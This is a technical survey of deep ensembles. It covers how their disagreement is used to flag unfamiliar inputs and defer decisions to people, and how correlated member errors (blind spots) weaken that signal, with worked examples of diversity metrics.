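# Correlated errors and diversity failures in deep ensembles

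## Deep ensembles and what their disagreement is meant to show

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task and then used together, usually by averaging their predictions. The members normally share the same architecture and training data, and differ only in the random numbers used in training. An ensemble tends to make fewer mistakes than a single network. Disagreement is any measure of how far the members' predictions differ on one input. Engineers can measure it on a new input without knowing the right answer, and large disagreement suggests that the input is unlike the training data. They use it to decide which predictions to distrust and when a machine should hand a decision to a person.

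Disagreement can fail as a warning signal when members make the same mistakes. A shared error is an input on which two or more members give the same wrong answer. An ensemble has a blind spot when all or nearly all of its members are wrong in the same way about a whole kind of input. Disagreement then stays low, so it gives no warning. How useful disagreement is as a safeguard depends on how common such cases are.

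### Training and combining the members

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that most later work follows. Neural networks tend to give overconfident predictions. The leading remedy at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. This makes it harder to implement and slower to train than an ordinary network. The ensemble method needs only small changes to ordinary training.

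Each network outputs a probability distribution. In classification, where the task is to choose one of K labels, that means K probabilities. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, the network outputs the mean μ and the variance σ² of a bell curve. Training then uses a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, already qualifies. For regression the loss on an observed value y is, up to a constant,

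$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A larger variance reduces the second term when the mean is far off but increases the first, so training pushes the variance towards the typical squared error.

The recipe repeats this training M times, five by default. Each network starts from its own random initialization of the weights and sees the training examples in its own random order. All of them train on the full dataset, because giving each network its own resample of the data made results worse in the authors' experiments. The runs don't interact, so they can run in parallel. Optional adversarial training shifts each training input slightly in the direction that raises the loss and trains on the shifted copy as well. Random initialization can be enough to produce different networks because the loss has many local optima, which are settings of the weights that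 no small change improves, and separate runs may end in different ones.

The combined classification is a plain average. If $p_m$ stands for the list of probabilities that member m gives to the labels, the ensemble's own list is

$$p=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_M}{M}.$$

For regression, the same averaging gives a mixture of M bell curves, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging reduced the error rate of the top prediction from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) describes deep ensembles as the default way to quantify uncertainty in deep learning when the extra computation is acceptable, and disagreement as the mechanism that makes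 them work.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself is noisy, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Heads and tails are equally likely before the toss, and studying the coin further will not help predict the result. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

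Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to show why that definition needs care. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B. Every B input has the same label, set by one hidden coin toss. The training data are all of kind A, whose labels are random and unrelated to that toss. One labelled B example would reveal the label of every B input, so the uncertainty about B is a lack of knowledge, but no number of further A examples would reduce it. The same can be true of unfamiliar inputs, so it is safer to define epistemic uncertainty by its source, as whatever uncertainty stems from the model's ignorance, whether or not the available data could remove it. Usage in the field is loose, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls it incoherent.

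The distinction matters when a system can decline to answer, because the reason for its uncertainty affects whether it would help to wait, collect data or ask someone. It may not matter if the system has to answer regardless.

### Splitting the total

An ensemble offers a way to separate the two. For regression, the variance of the combined prediction is the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

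The first term is the average noise variance that the members predict. The second term, the disagreement, is the variance of their means around the ensemble mean μ(x). If two members predict means of 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the ensemble mean is 12, the average member variance is 1, the disagreement is 4 and the total variance is 5.

Classification needs a different yardstick, because labels have no mean. The usual one is entropy, $H[p]=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label is equally likely. The split has the same form:

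$$\underbrace{H[p]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\Big(H[p]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]\Big)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The last term equals the average divergence of the members from their averaged prediction. It is never negative, because averaging different distributions gives a distribution that is flatter than the members are on average, and it is zero only when all members output identical probabilities.

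An example with two members and two labels shows what the split does. In the first ensemble, one member gives the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. In the second, both members give 0.5 and 0.5. The combined prediction is 0.5 and 0.5 in both ensembles, so a user who looked only at that could not tell them apart. The table gives the entropies in bits, with a third ensemble added for comparison.

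| Member predictions | Combined prediction | Total | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 0.5/0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.9/0.1 | 0.9/0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first situation to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses, and the second to several doctors who all find the case too unclear to diagnose. In the third row, the members are confident and unanimous, and the numbers are the same whether the first label is right or wrong, because neither formula includes the correct answer.

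For classification, the disagreement term is also called mutual information, the amount that learning the true label would reveal about which weights are right. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived both splits for Bayesian networks, which average over all weight settings in proportion to their plausibility given the data. An ensemble averages over a few trained networks instead. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that these networks vary only through the randomness of training, so their disagreement reflects only that source of variation. Calling the members' average uncertainty "aleatoric" and their disagreement "epistemic" is therefore an interpretation of what the formulas compute.

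### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a stark case by training networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then giving them images of letters in the same size. No answer from 0 to 9 is correct for a letter, so the networks should spread probability nearly evenly over the ten digits. Adding networks to the ensemble did make its predictions more spread out. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which was new to them but resembles the 1s in the training data.

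In control tasks, the model's own actions can cause the shift. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, studied a simulated racing car whose driving network learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying an expert's steering, throttle and braking from recorded images. Every training image comes from the expert's driving. When the network drives, a small steering error takes the car slightly off the expert's line, so the next image is slightly unusual and the next error may be larger. The errors compound until the car reaches positions that appear in no demonstration. Faulty sensors and changed physical conditions have a similar effect. Detecting the shift is useful in practice because the system can then defer or fall back on a safe controller, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026)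 note in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

### Deference rules

A deference rule passes a decision to a person or another trusted decision-maker when some signal is high enough. When the signal is disagreement, the ensemble acts if its disagreement D(x) on the input x is at most a threshold, and defers otherwise. *DISEIL* (2026) finds the same structure in five published methods for teaching robots and other agents by demonstration, which differ only in the number they compare with the threshold. In each method, the current model acts until that number crosses the threshold. The expert then takes over, and the method adds the expert's actions to the training data.

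EnsembleDAgger, introduced by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), uses disagreement among ensemble members to help decide when a learner may act. The learner is an ensemble (ten networks in an inverted-pendulum task), and it may act only when two conditions hold. The variance of the members' proposed actions must be below one threshold, a condition called the doubt rule, and their average action must be within a second threshold of the expert's. Only the second condition requires the expert's answer each time, so the doubt rule is attractive for a system that will later work with little supervision. Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts rarely go near failure, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous, and that the learner is confident only in states similar to those in its training data. A later method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when the members disagree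 or when a separate estimate gives the task a poor chance of success. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

This approach also requires choosing a disagreement threshold. Lowering it catches more doubtful cases but sends more easy ones to the expert. It can be set using only familiar data. Petrazzini and Antonelo, for example, set theirs so that disagreement falls below it on 98% of the expert's own examples, though they use disagreement as a training penalty rather than to call for help.

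### The argument for trusting disagreement

Behind these rules lies a chain of reasoning that their users seldom write out in full:

1. Training data make the members agree on familiar inputs.
2. On unfamiliar inputs nothing forces agreement, so the members differ.
3. Therefore, when the ensemble is wrong, its members usually differ.
4. Therefore, deferring on disagreement catches most errors.

Premise 1 rests on how training works. Every member is trained to reproduce the same labels, so the members should make much the same predictions wherever examples are plentiful. Premise 2 holds that away from those examples, training no longer pushes the members to agree, so differences in their random starts and data order can affect their predictions. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) states both premises for an ensemble of three generative models, describing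 their outputs as consistent for valid requests and divergent for requests outside the range of the training data. Other authors word the second premise more carefully. Mittag and colleagues write that members "often" disagree more where training support is weak. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, observes that an ensemble never compares a new input with its training data. Whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs therefore has to be checked by experiment in each application.

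Premise 3 moves from unfamiliar inputs to errors. This step further assumes that most errors fall on unfamiliar inputs, and that members which are free to differ on those inputs do not give the same wrong answer. Simple arithmetic makes the second assumption look plausible. Suppose an unfamiliar image has ten possible labels, and each of five members independently has an even chance of being wrong. All five are wrong together about 3% of the time. If each wrong member also picks evenly among the nine wrong labels, all five give the same wrong label about once in 210,000 cases. Both figures depend on the members being independent. Error correlation is how much more often members are wrong together than independence would predict.

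Premise 4 makes this a claim about a working system, and its measure of success is the share of the ensemble's errors on which disagreement exceeds the threshold. Suppose an ensemble makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. If disagreement exceeds the threshold on 45 of those 50, the rule sends 90% of the errors to a person, who can correct them. The other five go ahead without review. The rule may also send the person 200 correct decisions, which takes up the person's time but does not count against the premise.

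## How to measure shared errors

Premise 3 of the argument for trusting disagreement is about how often members are wrong together. An engineer can test it by running two members on inputs with known labels and counting the four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented for an example with 1,000 images and ten possible labels.

| | Second member right | Second member wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First member right | 860 | 40 |
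| First member wrong | 40 | 60 |

Suppose two ensemble members are each wrong on 100 images, with 60 images in common. They give the same wrong label on 45 of those 60 and different wrong labels on the other 15. The common measures of diversity and shared error summarize these numbers in different ways. For a larger ensemble, researchers usually average a measure over all pairs of members.

### Counting disagreements and joint errors

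*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines pairwise disagreement as the share of inputs on which two members predict different labels. In the example it is (40 + 40 + 15)/1,000, or 9.5%, and computing it doesn't require the true labels. Exactly one member is right on 80 images, or 8%. Some papers also call this second share "disagreement", although computing it does require the true labels. Calling it the "split rate" avoids the confusion.

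The joint error rate, or double-fault rate, is the share of inputs on which both members are wrong, here 6%. If the members failed independently, it would be the product of their separate error rates, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they are wrong together six times as often as independent members would be. This ratio is easy to read but hard to compare across tasks, because its maximum depends on accuracy. The ratio can reach at most 10 for two members that are each wrong 10% of the time, and at most 100 for two that are each wrong 1% of the time.

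The phi coefficient puts the same comparison on a fixed scale. It is the ordinary correlation between two variables that equal 1 when a member fails and 0 when it succeeds. With separate error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and joint error rate $p_{12}$,

$$\phi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

In the example, φ = 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. Independent errors give 0, and members that fail on exactly the same inputs give 1.

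Measures that record only whether each member is right or wrong can't show whether two failing members give the same wrong answer, which determines whether a deference rule can detect the failure. Wrong agreement is the share of pairwise comparisons in which both members are wrong with the same label, 4.5% in the example. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) illustrates it with five members and three inputs, which makes 30 comparisons. All five members give the same wrong label on one input, which accounts for 10 pairs, and two more pairs share a wrong label on another input, so wrong agreement is 12/30, or 0.4. The paper also defines wrong disagreement, which covers pairs that are both wrong with different labels, 7 of the 30 here. The verbal definition of wrong disagreement is the one to reuse, because the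 paper's formula also adds half of every pair in which only one member is wrong.

A related measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the inputs that both get wrong. In the example, this is 45/60, or 75%, compared with 11% if each model picked evenly among nine wrong labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure, with a chance level of 0.127 on one of its datasets.

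### Adjusting agreement for chance

Accurate members agree often simply because they are both usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this when comparing image networks with each other and with people. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which two decision makers are both right or both wrong, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their accuracies. Independent decision makers would match on a share

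$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

and error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The example has $c_{\text{obs}}=0.92$ and $c_{\text{exp}}=0.82$, so κ = 0.10/0.18, again about 0.56. Error consistency equals φ when the two members have equal error rates and differs from it when one is more accurate. Geirhos and colleagues found that sixteen standard image networks were more consistent with one another than human observers were with each other in all three of their experiments with altered images such as silhouettes.

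Two members that fail on exactly the same images have an error consistency of 1, even if they never choose the same wrong label. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, to fix this, for a study of whether language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. It also uses the probabilities that a model assigns, so that outputs of 0.49/0.51 and 0.51/0.49 count as nearly the same. The observed agreement is the chance that two labels match when one is drawn from each model's output, averaged over inputs:

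$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k}p_1(k\mid x)\,p_2(k\mid x).$$

For the chance level, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct label. With K labels, independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly would agree at the rate

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}.$$

CAPA then applies the same normalization as error consistency. The two measures are equal when there are only two labels and each prediction puts all its probability on one. If the members in the example put all their probability on one label, $c^p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.905, $c^p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.811 and CAPA is 0.50. This is lower than the error consistency because CAPA counts 15 of the 60 joint errors as disagreements.

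| Measure | Example | Independent members | Needs labels | Separates different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | 9.5% | 18.9% | No | Yes |
| Joint error rate | 6% | 1% | Yes | No |
| Phi coefficient | 0.56 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Wrong agreement | 4.5% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Error consistency | 0.56 | 0 | Yes | No |
| CAPA | 0.50 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

All of these estimates become noisy when errors are rare. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 test inputs per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Its reanalysis of influential comparisons between networks and brains found that many reported differences were not statistically reliable. Many deployed ensembles are more than 90% accurate, so their engineers need larger or deliberately harder test sets.

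### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Error correlation limits what averaging can achieve. Take M members that each predict a number, and let $e_m$ be the error of member m on a randomly chosen input. Suppose the errors average zero over inputs, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The ensemble's error $\bar e$ is the average of the members' errors. The variance of their sum contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

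$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change ρσ². With σ² = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the average of ten members' predictions has an error variance of 55, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

The effective size of the ensemble is the number of independent members that would give the same variance. Setting the expression equal to $\sigma^2/M_{\text{eff}}$ gives

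$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

Ten members with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent members. Adding more members at that correlation can't raise the effective size above 2, because the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
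| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula also works for classification, with φ as the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) applies it to pools of four different models that outline structures in medical images. The average effective size ranged from about 1.6 to 2.9 across tasks, and it also changed with the quality threshold below which an outline counted as a failure.

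Correlation between ensemble members has to be calculated from their errors, because the answers of accurate members are always correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows the problem with using answers instead, in a setting where a language model repeatedly accepts or rejects the same items. An accurate model consistently accepts correct items and rejects incorrect ones, so its votes look almost perfectly correlated when the two groups are pooled. Two models in the study seemed far more correlated than the rest until the correlation was calculated separately for correct and incorrect items.

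Effective size describes the variance of an average, but it doesn't determine how often a majority of members is wrong or how often all of them are. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point about majorities with a group whose members sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise decide independently. The same construction illustrates the problem for blind spots, the inputs that every member gets wrong. Suppose that five members each have a 10% error rate. On a random half of inputs they all copy a single answer, and on the other half they err independently. Every pair has φ = 0.5, and all five are wrong on 5.0% of inputs. Suppose instead that errors occur only on 18.2% of inputs, where each member fails independently with probability 0.55. The error rate and φ are unchanged, but all five are wrong on only 0.9% of inputs. An engineer who cares about blind spots should therefore count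 unanimous errors directly.

### Disagreement and the ensemble's error

In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, published an exact relation between disagreement and error, now known as the ambiguity decomposition. Let members predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for a true value y, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each member's error is $(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Squaring this and averaging over members removes the cross term, because the deviations from $\bar f$ sum to zero. Rearranging gives

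$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2}_{\text{average member loss}}-\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble loss}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average member's. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give a version for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Their equation reverses the subtraction, setting ensemble loss minus average loss equal to the variance. That would make ensembles worse than their average member and contradicts the inequality just before it in the paper.

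The true value y does not appear in the disagreement term. Suppose again that two members predict 10 and 14, so the ensemble predicts 12 and the disagreement is 4. If the true value is 13, the average member loss is 5 and the ensemble loss is 1. If the true value is 20, those losses rise to 68 and 64, but the disagreement is still 4. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that the average member error must be large when disagreement is large, but can also be large when disagreement is small. They added that members with a strong common bias agree even on inputs outside the training set.

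Combining the decomposition with the variance formula shows how much of the error disagreement can miss. When errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

Ten members with σ² = 100 and ρ = 0.5 have an expected disagreement of 45, the same as ten members with σ² = 50 and independent errors. The ensemble's mean squared error is 55 in the first case and 5 in the second.

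*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves exact decompositions of this kind for a wide range of losses, including cross-entropy. For the plain error rate, however, the effect of diversity depends on the labels. Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question and one disagrees with the other two. If the majority is right, the average member error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so voting lowers the error by 1/3. If the majority is wrong, the average member error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so voting raises the error by 1/3. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should balance diversity against the members' own errors instead of maximizing it.

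### Why independent training does not give independent errors

Members of a deep ensemble train separately from different random seeds, but their errors can still be correlated. Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a majority vote decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why developing programs separately does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

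Their argument considers all the programs that might have been written to the specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. For a deep ensemble, the corresponding population is all the networks that a training recipe could produce from different seeds, and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn member fails on x. Two members drawn independently both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs met in use, each member has an error rate of E[θ], and the joint error rate is E[θ²]. The gap between this and the independent prediction is

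$$E[\theta^2]-E[\theta]^2=\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for almost every input. So if some inputs are harder than others for the recipe, members will on average fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even though they exchange no information during training.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random and applies to both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The excess is small because the probabilities under the two conditions are close.

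A larger spread in difficulty has a much larger effect. Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.9. Then

$$E[\theta]=0.9(0.02)+0.1(0.9)=0.108,$$
$$E[\theta^2]=0.9(0.02)^2+0.1(0.9)^2\approx 0.081.$$

Each member of the five-member ensemble is wrong on 10.8% of inputs. Two members are both wrong on 8.1% of inputs, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent. All five are wrong on about 5.9% of inputs, almost all of them hard, compared with about one in 68,000 if errors were independent. The correlation φ between two members' errors is 0.72, so the five members are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. A majority vote lowers the error rate only from 10.8% to 9.9%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on hard inputs.

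Ensemble members can fail on the same input without giving the same wrong label, and this difference matters for premise 3. If every wrong member gives the same wrong label on a hard input, all five agree on that label for 59% of hard inputs, leaving a deference rule no disagreement to detect. If the wrong members choose evenly among nine wrong labels, all five give the same wrong label on fewer than one hard input in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee establish that members share failures. Whether they also share the wrong answer depends on what the training data and the architecture lead them to learn.

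The theorem describes averages over random draws of members, so a particular pair may still fail on entirely different inputs. The theorem also assumes that all members come from the same population; Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods, whose hard inputs need not coincide. A low error rate is not evidence of independence either, because the correlation depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with the failures concentrated on a few inputs. Five versions would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with the failures concentrated this way, it would take seventeen.

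Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs, written by coding agents to one specification, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

### Shared errors and shared truth look the same

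All the measures of error correlation above require labels, which a deployed ensemble does not have. Any score computed from predictions alone, including the entropy split, is the same whether a unanimous ensemble is right or wrong.

Statistical methods can estimate error rates from unlabelled predictions only by adding assumptions. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, infers a hidden category for each item from how the raters agree, and assumes that their errors are independent given that category. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out that treating the hidden category as the truth is a further assumption, which cannot be tested from the raters' outputs. For numerical scores, comparing raters can reveal that one scores higher than another, but not a bias they all share.

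An engineer can measure shared errors by having people check a random sample of the ensemble's unanimous predictions. If 300 checks find no error, the error rate among unanimous predictions is below 1% with about 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample, so it may not hold after a distribution shift.

### Diversity scores partly measure accuracy

Even with labels, a diversity score is hard to interpret without the members' accuracy. Two members can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so two members that are each 95% accurate disagree on at most 10% of inputs. Theisen and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement rate by the average error rate. They prove, under a mild condition on the ensemble, that this ratio is an upper limit on the fraction by which majority voting can reduce the average error rate. If the ratio is 0.3, voting removes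 at most 30% of the average member's errors.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested how far common scores reflect accuracy. The study took 30 language models and formed all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four, using their answers to 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The outcome was the accuracy of the group's majority vote minus that of its best member. Kim compared this gain with five scores:

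- strict diversity, the share of questions that two models do not both get right
- the split rate
- the joint error rate
- error overlap, the joint error rate divided by strict diversity
- focal diversity, which is based on how many members fail when a chosen member fails.

The table gives results for groups of three. The second column shows the share of the variation in each score's ranks explained by the accuracies of the best and average members. The last two columns show each score's rank correlation with the gain, before and after adjusting for those accuracies.

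| Score | Explained by accuracy | Correlation with gain | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | 98.9% | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| Split rate | 92.2% | −0.67 | +0.29 |
| Joint error rate | 85.7% | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Error overlap | 56.4% | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | −0.54 | +0.05 |

Adjusting for accuracy reverses the sign of the correlation for three scores and nearly eliminates the correlation for focal diversity. Without that adjustment, the correlations suggest that diversity hurts and overlapping errors help. Only the joint error rate kept its negative correlation in all of Kim's checks, which included a second benchmark, and the strength of that correlation varied from about −0.18 to −0.57. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups of three, although in every group some model was right on questions that the best member got wrong.

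Part of this dependence is algebraic. The average error rate of two members always equals their joint error rate plus half their split rate. In the opening example, 10% = 6% + 8%/2. At a fixed average accuracy, a higher split rate therefore always means a lower joint error rate, so the two are not separate evidence of diversity.

Kim's groups mix models of very different ability, whereas members of a deep ensemble usually have nearly equal accuracy. But the same problem arises when engineers compare training methods, because a method that makes members differ may also make each of them worse. Suppose a new method doubles each member's error rate in the opening example from 10% to 20% and leaves φ at 0.56. The split rate rises from 8% to 14%, which looks like a gain in diversity, but both members are now wrong on 13% of inputs, up from 6%.

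## Whether members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs

Premise 2 of the argument for trusting disagreement holds that members differ on unfamiliar inputs, and premise 3 that they usually differ when the ensemble is wrong. Researchers have tested both by giving trained ensembles data that differ from the training data in a known way. Average disagreement usually rises on such data, but the rise can be too small to be useful, and in image classifiers it mostly duplicates information already available from the individual members' predictions.

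### Early evidence from corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They focused mainly on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with 80% confidence, about 800 of them are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

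Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and with several methods that need less computation than an ensemble. These included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network and averages its predictions over many passes, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence to fit held-out familiar data.

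Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Ensembles stayed the most accurate, and under heavier distortion they also had the lowest calibration error. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions but much less well on severe ones. Most of an ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, though larger ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

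Results on other data were similar but not uniform. Text classifiers trained on ten newsgroup topics were tested on messages about ten others, and only the ensemble's predictions were consistently more spread out on the new topics. In a test of predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the input categories with random values. The ensemble did best at most levels, but dropout had a better Brier score once the share exceeded 60%. On MNIST, a Bayesian network performed best on shifted digits.

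These results favour ensembles, but they are weaker evidence for premise 2 because they concern the averaged prediction. Averaging lowers confidence wherever members differ, including on familiar inputs, and single networks tend to be overconfident on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. An ensemble can therefore be better calibrated on distorted images even if unfamiliarity does not make its members disagree more.

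### Comparing inputs with equal member uncertainty

Abe and colleagues tested premise 2 more directly. They trained five networks of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10, and five of each of three architectures on ImageNet, varying only the initialization and the order of the training data. They compared disagreement on the original test images with disagreement on three kinds of shifted data:

- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new test sets that other researchers collected by following the original procedures
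- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes images from ImageNet
- artificially distorted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images.

Their measure of a prediction's uncertainty is $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one label has all the probability. Like entropy, it splits the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{U(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \operatorname{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

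For two members that predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, the average member uncertainty is 0.18, the disagreement is 0.32 and the total is 0.50.

Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as premise 2 predicts. Abe and colleagues then compared only images with the same average member uncertainty. At each level of uncertainty, average disagreement was nearly identical on familiar and shifted data. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant, and this held across architectures and datasets. If unfamiliarity itself made members diverge, they should have disagreed more on the shifted images in this comparison.

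An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose disagreement averages 0.01 on images where the members are individually confident and 0.10 on images where they are unsure, whether or not the images are familiar. If members are confident on 90% of familiar images but only 60% of shifted images, average disagreement is 0.019 on the familiar images and 0.046 on the shifted ones. Disagreement more than doubles only because the shifted set has a larger share of images on which members are individually unsure.

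The experiment is therefore consistent with premise 2 as worded, since members do differ more on shifted data. It counts against the stronger claim that disagreement detects unfamiliarity that no single member can, because Abe and colleagues found that confident members differed about as little on shifted images as on familiar ones. The stronger claim matters most when every member is confident. If unfamiliarity led confident members to choose different labels, a deference rule would catch cases that a single network's confidence misses.

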